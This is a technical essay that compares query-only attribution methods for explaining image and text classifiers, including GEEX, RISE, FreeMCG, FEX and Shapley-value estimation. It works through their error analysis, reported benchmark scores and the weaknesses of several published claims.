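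Integrated Gradients needs the average of the gradients at several points between the baseline and the input. Spreading 2,500 pairs over these points doesn't increase the error if the gradient is the same at all of them. If the gradients differ, they partly cancel in the average, but the variances of their errors still add up. With ten points whose gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other, the relative error is ten times as large.

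However, a ranking can be useful even when errors make the individual values useless. Suppose the gradient of the 299 by 299 image is zero except in a 29 by 29 pixel patch, where all 2,523 values equal 1. After 2,500 pairs, each estimate has a standard deviation of about 1. The relative error is still 107, but a value from the patch outranks a value from elsewhere about 76 percent of the time. Averaging the estimates over 8 by 8 pixel squares and three colour channels reduces the standard deviation to about 0.07, and the patch stands out clearly. This works because all the values in the patch have the same sign. If they alternated between 1 and $-1$, averaging would cancel the signal too.

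### How wide should the noise be?

The noise width $\sigma$ drops out of the formula only because the function is linear and its outputs are exact. Suppose instead that every output carries an independent random error with standard deviation $\tau$. This adds

$$\frac{p\,\tau^2}{2n\sigma^2\|g\|^2}$$

to the relative error. For a gradient of length 1 and $\tau = 0.01$, the addition is a negligible $0.005\,p/n$ at $\sigma = 0.1$. At $\sigma = 0.01$ it is $0.5\,p/n$, and at $\sigma = 0.001$ it is $50\,p/n$, which is fifty times the error from the sampling itself. Rounding can be worse, because extra queries add nothing once all the rounded answers are identical.

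With wide noise, the estimator converges to the slope of a smoothed version of the function. A sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 at $x = 0$, but with $\sigma = 3$ the estimator converges to about 0.115. For exact outputs, Duchi and colleagues recommend making the noise as narrow as one likes, since their bound on the bias shrinks in proportion to the noise's width. This works well for estimating the gradient at a point, but it can make an explanation worse because narrow noise doesn't reach beyond a saturated region.

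Luo, Barut and Jin (2021), in *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, chose the noise width by trial and error. With very little noise, the network's predictions did not change and the estimated map was close to zero, while with too much, the images looked like random pixels. They settled on a $\sigma$ of around 0.02, which changed the predicted probabilities without changing the images much. Zhang and colleagues used a variance of 1.0, although the two papers may scale pixel values differently. One can check a width by querying a few dozen noisy copies and seeing whether their outputs vary by much more than the rounding.

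### Patches, smooth masks and flat regions

The simplest way to reduce the error is to reduce $p$. If all pixels in a patch receive the same noise, the patch counts as one feature. A 224 by 224 image contains 784 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which equals the number of pixels in the digit, so 2,500 pairs again give a relative error of 0.31.

The drawback is that the estimate for a patch is the sum of its pixels' gradients, which can cancel. If a model detects an edge by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour, raising both by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so a patch that contains both gets an attribution of zero. RISE also loses detail by using smooth masks. Each mask has only 49 random cells, which is enough if importance varies slowly across the image, but details much smaller than a cell blur into their surroundings.

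Luo and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the map consists of a few flat regions with sharp borders. They start from the best linear fit to the outputs around the input, which estimates the same quantity as C-LIME. Without further assumptions, the fit's error shrinks only as $\sqrt{p/n}$. They therefore choose the map with the smallest total variation (the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels) among those that agree with the observed outputs up to a tolerance. This is a linear program, which their software solves in under three seconds for a 28 by 28 map.

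If $s$ pairs of neighbouring pixels differ in a true map of $p$ pixels, estimating the map takes on the order of $s\sqrt{p}$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a single 5 by 5 region in a 28 by 28 map, $s$ is 20 and $s\sqrt{p}$ is 560, compared with $p = 784$. For a finely textured map, $s\sqrt{p}$ is larger than $p$, so assuming that few neighbours differ saves no queries. The count may also be too low, because it treats one term in the theorem as constant. That term is the smallest positive singular value of the matrix that takes differences between neighbours, and it shrinks as the image grows.

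The same assumption led them to change the noise. Independent noise is best for an ordinary linear fit, but theirs is correlated so that neighbouring pixels often differ sharply, which helps locate the borders.

The test used 500 ImageNet photographs and the classifier VGG-19, with 8 by 8 patches and 6,000 queries per explanation. Explanations were scored by the share of the image that had to be masked, most important parts first, before the predicted class changed. With black masking, the average was 5.6 percent for the method and 8.6 percent for Grad-CAM. It was 5.9 percent for KernelSHAP, a query-only method that estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear fit. With the image's mean colour as the mask, KernelSHAP was clearly better, at 7.4 percent against 11.6 percent for the tested method.

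Without the total-variation penalty, the paper's own method needed 6.2 percent with black masking and 11.8 percent with the mean colour. The standard errors are about half a percentage point, so these results don't show a clear benefit from the penalty. The patches alone had probably made the problem small enough for 6,000 queries.

### Noise in one block at a time

Zhang and colleagues add noise to only one randomly placed rectangle per query. The error in a pixel's estimate comes mainly from noise in other pixels, and a rectangle that covers a tenth of the image adds noise to only a tenth of those pixels. They prove that this method lowers the variance of every pixel's estimate.

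However, the proof assumes that each pixel receives noise as many times as it would without blocks. If each block covers a tenth of the image, this takes ten times as many queries. For a linear function and an image divided into nine fixed blocks, using $n$ mirrored pairs per block reduces the relative error from $(p+1)/n$ to $(p/9+1)/n$, but takes $9n$ pairs in total. With $n$ pairs in total, the error is $(p+9)/n$, slightly worse than without blocks.

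In their experiment, the cosine similarity to the exact gradient rose from 0.15 to 0.39 when the blocks shrank from half the image to a tenth. They do not report the number of queries for each figure, so extra queries may account for some of the rise. Small blocks could also have an advantage that the linear calculation leaves out, because they keep most of the image intact and the smoothed function should then be closer to the original.

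Their main experiments used 1,000 noisy copies, a 3 by 3 grid of blocks and 50 steps for Integrated Gradients. If every step has its own copies, one explanation takes 50,000 queries, or 450,000 if every block also has its own. RISE used 8,000. The table gives the insertion-minus-deletion scores calculated from their results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
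| Integrated Gradients, estimated gradients | 0.545 | 0.582 |
| Integrated Gradients, exact gradients | 0.503 | 0.549 |
| RISE | 0.470 | 0.508 |
| Plain gradient, estimated | 0.433 | 0.476 |
| Plain gradient, exact | 0.425 | 0.469 |

Estimated gradients scored higher than exact gradients despite resembling them only loosely, so the higher score did not come from estimating the gradient accurately. Integrated Gradients also scored higher than RISE, but it probably used at least six times as many queries, which makes its lead hard to interpret.

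### Only realistic variants

Most random noise turns a photograph into something no camera would produce. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, restrict the altered inputs to realistic images. Their method, FreeMCG, relies on a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to remove noise from images:

1. Add noise of varying strength to the input and let the diffusion model remove it in a single step. Each result is a plausible variant of the original.
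2. Query the classifier with every variant.
3. For each pixel, compute the covariance between its value and the classifier's outputs across the variants. Weight the outputs so that the predicted class counts positively and the other classes negatively.

C-LIME would divide this covariance by the covariance of the inputs to recover a slope, but FreeMCG deliberately omits the division. Its result approximates the gradient multiplied by the covariance matrix of the variants. This multiplication amplifies directions in which realistic images vary and suppresses the rest. Kim and colleagues write the method in terms of logits, the scores a classifier converts to probabilities. Log probabilities work equally well, because the weights sum to zero and any constant added to all logits cancels, but the user needs precise probabilities for all classes.

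The supplement to the version published in 2025 specifies 100 variants at each of seven noise levels, so one explanation takes only about 700 queries, plus 700 runs of the diffusion model on the user's own hardware. That is far too few queries to estimate the full gradient of a 256 by 256 colour image, which has 196,608 entries, but it can be enough for an explanation if the variants differ in only a few important ways.

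Kim and colleagues evaluated the maps with ROAD, a test that fills in deleted pixels from their neighbours and measures how quickly the classifier's accuracy falls. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell faster with FreeMCG's maps than with those from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. In the supplement, RISE and SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP, did better than FreeMCG. Of the seven methods compared there, FreeMCG was the most stable under small changes to the input, with an average sensitivity of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for RISE and 1.32 for Integrated Gradients.

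Restricting the variants to realistic images can hide some of a model's behavior from an auditor. If a classifier responds to a faint pattern that the diffusion model removes as noise, none of the variants will contain the pattern and the map will not show it. The user also needs a diffusion model for the right kind of image. Kim and colleagues had to train one for chest X-rays.

### One training run for many explanations

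All the methods so far start from scratch with every input. Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2025), in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, train a second neural network to produce the attributions. Their method, FEX, makes its queries during training:

1. The explainer network receives an image and assigns each part of it a probability of being kept.
2. Draw five random masks from these probabilities and query the model with the masked images.
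3. Reward each mask with the model's output divided by the number of parts it keeps. Masks that preserve the prediction with few parts earn the most.
4. Adjust the explainer so that masks with above-average rewards become more likely.

The last step applies the log-likelihood trick behind the Gaussian estimator to the probabilities of the masks, so it needs no gradients from the model being explained. After training, the probability of keeping a part is its attribution. These attributions do not satisfy completeness.

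One pass over 1.3 million ImageNet images with five masks each takes about 6.5 million queries. Pan and colleagues report that it took about five hours on one A100 graphics processor. A smaller version trained on 50,000 images would need about 250,000 queries. After training, each explanation takes one run of the explainer and no queries. RISE uses 8,000 queries per image, so the large version uses fewer queries in total after about 800 explanations, and the small one after about 30.

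They tested it on a vision transformer with 5,000 images. They removed the most important parts of each image first and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The negative test removes the least important parts first, so higher is better.

| Method | Most important first | Least important first | Time for 1,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEX, 1.3 million images | 0.322 | 0.730 | 7 seconds |
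| FEX, 50,000 images | 0.357 | 0.689 | not reported separately |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.428 | 0.722 | 312 seconds |
| RISE | 0.504 | 0.723 | 260 seconds |
| Random ranking | 0.635 | 0.579 | not reported |

RISE had only 100 queries per image in this comparison, a small fraction of what its developers used, so the gap between it and FEX is weak evidence of how RISE performs with a full budget. Integrated Gradients also had a budget of 100, which is within its usual range. Even so, the small version of FEX did worse than both when the least important parts were removed first.

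The explainer in these tests had the same architecture as the model, which someone with only query access may not know. With a different architecture, a U-Net, the first score was 0.335, so the choice of architecture matters little. The training data matters more, because FEX assumes that new inputs resemble the ones it was trained on. It makes no queries for a new input, so nothing in the process reveals when an explanation is wrong. If the model's owner updates the model, the user has to train the explainer again, which takes another 6.5 million queries.

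## Can estimated gradients match Integrated Gradients on images?

GEEX, short for gradient-estimation-based explanation, is Cai and Wunder's query-only counterpart to Integrated Gradients. It follows the same line from baseline to input but replaces the exact gradients with estimates. Unlike FEX, it needs no training. In their experiments, each explanation used 5,000 queries, and GEEX scored slightly higher than Integrated Gradients on small greyscale images but lower on large colour photographs, by an amount that depended on the test.

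### Flat regions in large images

Saturation affects estimated gradients as much as exact ones. For the sigmoid at $x = 6$, a mirrored pair with noise of $\pm 1$ gives a slope of only 0.003.

Large images can cause the same failure in another way. In the first version of their paper, from August 2023, Cai and Wunder prove that the mirrored estimate is exactly zero if every noisy copy gets the same output, however many queries are used. Independent noise on single pixels can produce nearly identical outputs, because the classifier can often still recognise the object. In their ImageNet examples, the raw estimates were noisiest for objects that filled much of the frame. They expect robust classifiers, such as those trained on deliberately distorted images, to be especially hard to explain this way.

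They also claim that the number of queries needed grows exponentially with image size, but for a linear function it grows only in proportion to image size.

### One random position per query

GEEX deals with saturation by leaving the flat region. The line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ is

$$x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha\,(x - x'), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

(The preprint has a minus sign after $x'$, which would lead away from the input.) The obvious method is to choose points on this line, estimate the gradient at each and average the estimates, but the user then has to divide the queries among the points. With 5,000 queries, 50 points get 100 queries each, and 500 points get only 10 each.

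Cai and Wunder avoid this choice by giving every query its own position:

1. Draw $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 1 and take the image at that point on the line.
2. Add a mask of Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ and query the model with the result.
3. Multiply the output by $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$, which gives a single-query estimate of the gradient.
4. Average over all $n$ queries and multiply by the difference between input and baseline.

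The attribution of feature $i$ is therefore

$$\xi_i = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\big(x(\alpha_k) + \varepsilon_k\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon_{k,i}}{\sigma^2}.$$

They also mirror the noise. The constant part of the output cancels exactly only if both queries in a pair use the same $\alpha$.

The sigmoid shows the effect with a baseline of $-6$, an input of 6 and mirrored noise of $\pm 1$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the point on the line is 0 and the estimated slope is 0.231, which gives 2.77 when multiplied by the distance of 12. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$ the sigmoid is nearly flat, and each pair gives only 0.11. The average of the three is 1.00, close to the true difference of 0.995. Such close agreement from three pairs is luck, and estimates from random draws would vary far more. But the estimate no longer depends on the slope at the input alone.

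An appendix to the preprint explains why such scattered queries can be combined. On a stretch of the line where the model is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere. The appendix proves that $m$ single-query estimates spread over this stretch are together as precise as $m$ queries at a single point on it. Spreading the queries out also leaves no gaps between points.

The noise does not depend on the image, so a user can generate the masks once and reuse them for every explanation. For 299 by 299 colour photographs, 2,500 masks take up about 2.7 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and their mirror images need no extra storage. Reuse also makes it practical to spend more computation on choosing good masks. However, on a linear model, the same masks produce the same errors in the estimated gradient for every image, so a spurious pattern can recur across maps and be mistaken for a property of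 the model.

### What holds only with many queries

Cai and Wunder prove that, given enough samples, GEEX has the main properties of Integrated Gradients. With few queries, only some of these properties hold exactly.

| Property | Meaning | With few queries |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If only one feature differs from the baseline and the output changes, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | The size and sign can be wrong |
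| Insensitivity | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | Fails by chance |
| Completeness | Attributions sum to the difference in output between input and baseline | Approximate |
| Implementation invariance | Models with identical outputs get identical attributions | Exact if the masks and positions are the same |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions | Exact if the masks and positions are the same |
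| Missingness | A feature equal to its baseline value gets zero | Exact |

Estimated gradients can violate insensitivity by a large margin. Suppose a linear model adds up 783 of a digit's 784 pixels, each with a slope of 1, and ignores the last one. With 2,500 mirrored pairs, the estimated slope for the ignored pixel has a standard deviation of 0.56, because the noise in that pixel correlates by chance with the outputs, which vary with all the other pixels.

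Completeness has a further problem that more queries do not solve. The preprint states that the estimator converges to the true gradient without bias, but at a fixed noise width it converges to the gradient of the smoothed function. The proof expands the output around a point on the line and places the remainder between two bounds. It then multiplies everything by a factor proportional to the noise. This factor is negative half the time, and the inequalities then reverse. The conclusion is still correct for functions with no terms beyond the quadratic, but $x^3$ is a counterexample.

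The attributions therefore sum to $f_\sigma(x) - f_\sigma(x')$, the difference between the model's average outputs over noisy copies of $x$ and of $x'$. For the sigmoid between $-6$ and 6, the exact difference without noise is 0.995. The attributions sum to 0.992 at $\sigma = 1$, a negligible error, but to 0.91 at $\sigma = 3$. An insurer who has to account for a premium exactly would need a small $\sigma$ and precise outputs.

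Cai and Wunder hope to use linearity to save queries. If a model is a sum of parts that depend on separate features, one could explain each part separately, with less noise from the others. But a user who can query only the complete model would have to add noise to one group of features at a time. Like adding noise in rectangular blocks, this saves no queries on a linear function.

### The experiment

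Cai and Wunder tested GEEX on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet. MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) both contain 28 by 28 greyscale images, and for each dataset they trained a small network with two convolutional layers and three dense layers. For ImageNet photographs they used Inception V3, a standard pretrained classifier that takes 299 by 299 colour images.

GEEX, RISE and LIME each had 5,000 queries per explanation. The noise width was 1.0 and the baseline black for the greyscale images, while the photographs had a noise width of 0.3 and a blurred copy of the input as the baseline. The comparison also included the raw gradient estimate, without a path or a baseline.

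The deletion score, for which higher is better, was measured with two rules for replacing removed pixels. The first uses the pixel's baseline value. This could favour methods that use the same baseline to compute their attributions, so the second draws the new value from a Gaussian.

| Method | MNIST, baseline | MNIST, Gaussian | Fashion-MNIST, baseline | Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian | ImageNet, baseline | ImageNet, Gaussian |
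|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.9434 | 0.9415 | 0.9275 | 0.9219 | 0.8805 | 0.9155 |
| GEEX | 0.9466 | 0.9486 | 0.9350 | 0.9362 | 0.7952 | 0.9058 |
| RISE | 0.9101 | 0.8896 | 0.8931 | 0.8708 | 0.7659 | 0.8699 |
| LIME | 0.8653 | 0.8692 | 0.8167 | 0.8085 | 0.6928 | 0.8837 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.8838 | 0.8452 | 0.8399 | 0.8341 | 0.3781 | 0.8557 |
| Raw gradient estimate | 0.8833 | 0.8519 | 0.8379 | 0.8341 | 0.3806 | 0.7289 |
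| Random order | 0.3085 | 0.3695 | 0.3567 | 0.4293 | 0.4003 | 0.7434 |

On the greyscale images, GEEX outperforms Integrated Gradients in all four columns, by 0.003 to 0.014. The table has no error intervals and each dataset has only one trained network, so the smallest leads could reverse with another network, and it is safer to treat the two methods as roughly equal.

The ImageNet scores are easier to interpret relative to the score for removing pixels in random order. With baseline replacement, GEEX covers 82 percent of the distance from the random score to the Integrated Gradients score, compared with 76 percent for RISE and 61 percent for LIME. With Gaussian replacement, GEEX covers 94 percent, but the distance is much shorter because random removal already scores 0.7434, so the 0.01 gap in that column understates how far apart GEEX and Integrated Gradients are. GEEX scores higher than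 RISE and LIME in every column.

The raw estimate and SmoothGrad get almost the same scores on the greyscale images, as expected for two methods with the same target. On ImageNet with Gaussian replacement, SmoothGrad does much better, scoring 0.8557 against 0.7289 for the raw estimate. The raw estimate does worse there than a random order, which suggests that 5,000 queries were too few.

With baseline replacement on ImageNet, both SmoothGrad and the raw estimate score below random. Cai and Wunder attribute this to saturation. But in the first version of the paper, which replaced removed pixels with black ones, they reported 0.9463 for SmoothGrad and 0.9488 for Integrated Gradients on the same classifier. Saturation at the input does not depend on the replacement rule, so it cannot fully explain the below-random scores.

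A plot of the deletion score against the number of queries shows GEEX approaching Integrated Gradients on Inception V3 with more queries. The 2023 version has similar plots for the raw estimate. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the improvement slowed after about 2,000 queries, while on ImageNet it was slow but continued throughout the range tested. This agrees with the linear formula, which predicts a much larger error for a photograph than for a digit.

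All of this evidence comes from three classifiers, two of which share an architecture, and from variants of a single score. It suggests that estimated gradients nearly match Integrated Gradients on small images and do worse on large ones, though the gap narrows with more queries.

### Why did GEEX score higher on the small images?

Cai and Wunder attribute GEEX's leads on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to denser sampling of the path. Integrated Gradients evaluates exact gradients at a limited number of points, whereas GEEX spreads thousands of queries over the whole path. They argue that estimating gradients at fixed points could at best match Integrated Gradients, but that using random positions could do better.

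The appendix proof does not support this argument. It compares many scattered single-query estimates with an estimate from the same number of queries at one point, so both sides use estimated gradients. It also assumes that the model is linear on the stretch in question, where Integrated Gradients needs only one exact gradient and makes no error.

Denser sampling could still help on a real network, where gradients fluctuate along the line, if Integrated Gradients used very few steps. The main text does not state the number of steps. If it was in the usual range of 20 to 300, the error of Integrated Gradients is probably small compared with GEEX's sampling error, which is considerable for 784 pixels even if the model is linear.

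Cai and Wunder also describe the single-query estimates as needing less computation than gradients, which is true only when comparing one query with one gradient. If a gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, 5,000 queries take as much as about 1,700 gradients. With that much computation, Integrated Gradients could sample the path very densely too.

The 2023 version allows a rough test because Cai and Wunder estimated gradients at fixed points along the line in that version. On MNIST, this earlier method scored 0.9395 and Integrated Gradients 0.9366, a lead of 0.0029. With random positions the lead was 0.0032, so denser sampling seems to have added almost nothing on MNIST. The earlier result also contradicts the claim that fixed points cannot do better than Integrated Gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the earlier method and Integrated Gradients scored almost the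 same (0.8979 and 0.8981), and the lead of 0.0075 appeared only in the later version. Other parts of the set-up may have changed as well. For example, the 2023 paper recommended explaining a cross-entropy over all classes instead of the score for one class.

Noise is a more likely cause. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 784 pixels has a typical length of 28, while the image vector of a typical digit has a length of about 9. In that case, GEEX integrates the gradients of a heavily smoothed model, while Integrated Gradients uses the original model. Smoothing may simply produce a pixel ranking that does better in a deletion test.

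A white-box method can estimate the same target by applying SmoothGrad at every point on the line, with the same noise width, and averaging the results. Cai and Wunder mention that SmoothGrad can be combined with other gradient methods, but they did not include this combination in their comparison. If it scored as high as GEEX, smoothing would explain GEEX's lead.

The comparison with the raw estimate has a similar gap, because GEEX adds both a path and a multiplication by $x_i - x'_i$. The multiplication alone should help on MNIST, where most pixels are black. With a black baseline, it gives those pixels an attribution of zero, so the deletion test doesn't start by replacing black pixels with black. Multiplying the raw estimate by the same difference, without a path, would show how much of the improvement from 0.8833 to 0.9466 comes from the multiplication and how much from the path.

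### Smoother masks for larger images

For ImageNet, Cai and Wunder smooth each noise mask with a 5 by 5 Gaussian filter (standard deviation 0.7 pixels) and rescale it to preserve the noise's overall strength. Neighbouring pixels then change together, so a mask is more likely to erase a local pattern and change the output. They acknowledge that smoothing breaks the estimator's assumption of independent noise and call this a trade-off between "usefulness and correctness". They recommend smoothing only for inputs with very many features.

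A linear model shows the size of this trade-off. The filter gives the noise in adjacent pixels a correlation of about 0.58. If the formula still multiplies each output by $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$, the estimate for a pixel converges to its own slope plus 0.58 times the slope of each adjacent pixel, plus smaller fractions of the slopes of more distant pixels. In a region where every slope is 1, the estimates converge to about 6. Where a model detects an edge by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour, slopes of 1 and $-1$ shrink to 0.42 and $-0.42$. The map therefore exaggerates uniform regions relative to fine detail, and completeness fails even with unlimited queries.

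In return, the estimates become less noisy. If the slopes vary slowly across the whole photograph, the relative squared error after 2,500 pairs falls from 107 to about 18. With an error this large, the individual values still mean little, but a ranking that benefits from groups of similar pixels can be useful despite it.

The 2023 version took a stronger form of the same idea from RISE. Cai and Wunder drew the noise on a coarse grid and enlarged it to the size of the image. On ImageNet, an 80 by 80 grid raised the deletion score of the raw estimate from 0.9026 to 0.9449, close to SmoothGrad's 0.9463. They chose the grid size that did best in their own trials, which gives the result a small advantage. On Fashion-MNIST, a 12 by 12 grid lowered the score from 0.8814 to 0.8764, because the images were small enough to estimate the gradient without it and the grid only removed detail.

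Integrating the coarse-grid estimate along the path lowered the ImageNet score again, from 0.9449 to 0.9207. That version used a black baseline, so multiplying by $x_i - x'_i$ magnified the errors in bright pixels. Cai and Wunder concluded that integration needs good gradient estimates. A user with a small query budget and a large image may get a better ranking from the smoothed gradient estimate alone, although it doesn't satisfy completeness.

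### Do similar maps mean similar gradients?

Cai and Wunder also compare the maps by eye. On photographs, both GEEX and Integrated Gradients highlight the grille of a school bus and the outline of a viaduct, while RISE highlights broad patches. They take this as a sign that GEEX recovers the same fine structure as Integrated Gradients.

The maps resemble each other partly because both methods multiply their averaged gradients by the same $x_i - x'_i$. When the baseline is a blurred copy of the image, this difference is largest at edges and in fine textures and close to zero in smooth areas, so even multiplying it by pure noise would produce a map with visible outlines. Comparing the averaged gradients before this multiplication would be a stricter test.

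The Fashion-MNIST examples show how much the multiplication can change what a user sees. In the 2023 version, SmoothGrad and the raw estimate highlighted the gap between the legs of trousers, the feature that distinguishes trousers from a dress. In the later version, GEEX and Integrated Gradients highlight the legs. They cannot highlight the gap because both it and the baseline are black. For a dress, they mark the bright fabric at the bottom centre, where trousers would have the gap. A user has to compare the trouser and dress maps to work out that the classifier uses the gap.

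Cai and Wunder (2023) measured how similar the maps were by scaling each one by its largest absolute value and averaging the differences over all pixels. By this measure, the maps from estimated gradients were closer to both SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients than the RISE maps were. The differences on ImageNet were no larger than on the greyscale images, even though the ImageNet maps looked much noisier. Cai and Wunder explain that most pixels in an ImageNet map have values near zero, which keeps the average difference low whether or not the important pixels agree.

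### Results with other classifiers

The deficit on Inception V3 may disappear with more queries. Zhang and colleagues' estimated version of Integrated Gradients outscored the exact one on ImageNet photographs, and they probably used at least ten times as many queries as GEEX. However, they did not test GEEX, and they used a different score.

*GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025) continues this line of work with a more general framework that relies on a proxy for the gradient.

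## Can queries explain text, tables and other inputs without a usable gradient?

Gaussian noise suits images because a pixel value plus 0.1 is still a pixel value. A text model also stores each word or word fragment as a number, but the numbers are arbitrary labels, so adding 1 to the label for "fever" might produce "curtain". Blood groups, postcodes and other categories in a table have the same problem. White-box methods avoid it by computing gradients with respect to the vectors that represent words inside the model, but a user who can only submit text has no access to those vectors.

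Cai and Wunder designed GEEX for image classifiers. Its successor, GEFA, can handle any type of input because it computes attributions in what Cai and colleagues call a proxy space. The simplest proxy space records only which features are present, so the text "not bad" becomes (1, 1) and "bad" alone becomes (0, 1). LIME uses the same representation. The model's output has no gradient with respect to these values because each feature is either present or absent. But the probability that a feature is present can take any value between 0 and 1, and the model's expected output changes smoothly with that probability.

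### What replaces an absent feature

The user has to decide what the model receives when a feature is off. In a text, the user can delete the word or replace it with a neutral placeholder. In a table, a common choice is to fill the gap with values from other rows of a dataset and average the outputs. Sarpong and Commey list this as the interventional version of the Shapley value and note that it ignores dependence between features. It can therefore produce rows with unrealistic combinations of values, such as a four-year-old with a driving licence.

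The choice of replacement value changes the result. In the flu tree, which splits at 38 degrees, replacing the patient's temperature with a baseline of 37 lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.2, a drop of 0.6. If the replacement comes from other patients, 30 percent of whom have a temperature above 38, the average output is 0.38, a drop of 0.42. Averaging over 100 rows also takes 100 queries for each on-off pattern, although drawing one random row per query gives the same average in the long run.

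### The Shapley value

The effect of switching a feature on usually depends on which other features are already present. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how players should divide a joint payoff, averages over all these situations. Let $P$ be the set of all $p$ features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. As Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, write it, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

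$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P\setminus\{i\}} \frac{1}{p\binom{p-1}{|S|}}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The difference in brackets is the feature's marginal contribution to $S$. The weights give every size of $S$ the same total influence. One gets the same result by adding the features to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when feature $i$ is added.

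Suppose a sentiment classifier returns these probabilities that a review is positive:

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.40 |
| "bad" | 0.10 |
| "not bad" | 0.70 |

Adding "not" to an empty text changes the output by $-0.10$, and adding it to "bad" changes it by $+0.60$, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. For "bad" the two changes are $-0.40$ and $+0.30$, so its value is $-0.05$. The values sum to 0.20, the difference between the outputs for the full and empty texts, as completeness requires. If the user replaced "not" with a placeholder instead of deleting it, and the classifier then returned 0.20 for "bad" instead of 0.10, the Shapley values would be 0.20 for "not" and 0 for "bad".

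The two-word text takes four queries. An exact calculation for $p$ features takes $2^p$ queries, which is 32,768 for a table with 15 columns and about $10^{15}$ for a text of 50 words. Larger inputs need an estimate.

### The slope of the expected output

Let feature $i$ be present with probability $q_i$, independently of the others, and let $F(q_1, \dots, q_p)$ be the model's expected output. This function is called the multilinear extension, because it is linear in each probability separately. It leads to the Shapley value in four steps:

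1. The expected output is $q_i$ times its value with feature $i$ present plus $1 - q_i$ times its value with the feature absent. The slope $\partial F/\partial q_i$ is therefore the expected marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a random set of the other features.
2. Set all probabilities to the same value $t$. A particular set $S$ of $s$ other features then occurs with probability $t^s(1-t)^{p-1-s}$.
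3. Let $t$ rise from 0 to 1. The integral of that probability is $s!\,(p-1-s)!/p!$, which equals $1/\big(p\binom{p-1}{s}\big)$.
4. This is exactly the weight of $S$ in the Shapley value, so

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial q_i}(t, \dots, t)\,dt .$$

Rundel and colleagues credit this integral form of the weights to Owen (1972). In the example, the slope for "not" is $-0.1 + 0.7t$. The word lowers the expected output when "bad" is mostly absent and raises it when "bad" is mostly present. The average slope from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ is 0.25, which is the Shapley value.

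The formula is the same as for Integrated Gradients, but applied to $F$ instead of the model. The path is a straight line from "everything absent" to "everything present". The model itself doesn't have to be differentiable anywhere, so the method works equally well for decision trees and for text.

### Estimating the slope from queries

GEFA is a path method that uses estimated gradients, and Cai and colleagues report that it gives unbiased estimates of Shapley values. The multilinear extension shows how this is possible. The log-likelihood trick behind the Gaussian estimator also works for switches:

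1. Draw $t$ at random between 0 and 1, keep each feature with probability $t$, and query the model with the result.
2. For each feature that is present, multiply the output by $1/t$. For each absent feature, multiply it by $-1/(1-t)$. These factors are the slopes of the log-probability of the switch positions.
3. Average over many queries.

Unlike the Gaussian estimator, this one has no smoothing bias and no noise width to choose, because the slopes of the expected output itself define the Shapley value.

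In this raw form, however, the estimate is very unstable. At $t = 0.01$ a feature is rarely present, but when it is, the factor is 100. The variance is in general infinite. The remedy is to average the factors over all values of $t$ that could have produced the same switch positions. This amounts to choosing the number of features to keep, $k$, uniformly at random and then choosing which $k$ to keep. With one query each for the full and the empty input, and $n$ queries with $k$ between 1 and $p - 1$, the estimate becomes

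$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{v(P) - v(\varnothing)}{p} + \frac{p-1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v(S_j)\,c_i(S_j),$$

where $c_i(S)$ is $1/k$ if feature $i$ is in $S$ and $-1/(p-k)$ if it isn't. In words, a feature scores above the average if the outputs tend to be higher for inputs that keep it than for inputs of the same size that drop it. For "not bad", each word starts with 0.10, half of the total difference. The output for "not" alone is 0.30 higher than for "bad" alone, so "not" gains 0.15 and "bad" loses 0.15, which gives 0.25 and $-0.05$ again.

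Each query adds as much to the present features as it subtracts from the absent ones, so the estimates satisfy completeness exactly after any number of queries, while GEEX satisfies it only approximately.

### How much does a marginal contribution waste?

The traditional way to estimate Shapley values is permutation sampling, which adds the features one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes the output. For a 50-word text, each order takes 49 queries besides those for the full and empty texts, and it gives one marginal contribution per word. Each of these 49 outputs affects the estimates for only two words, the one just added and the next one, whereas every output in the slope estimate above affects all 50. Cai and colleagues argue that computing marginal contributions can waste information in this way, and they report that GEFA's explanations are better than those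 of traditional sampling methods.

KernelSHAP also uses every output for every feature. It fits an additive model to the outputs, as LIME does, but requires the fit to be exact for the full and the empty input and weights a set of $k$ features by

$$\frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{k}\,k\,(p-k)}.$$

With four features, each set of one or three features gets a weight of 0.25, and each set of two gets 0.125. If the fit includes every possible set, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. If it uses a random selection of sets, the coefficients are slightly biased. Sarpong and Commey list a separate unbiased version.

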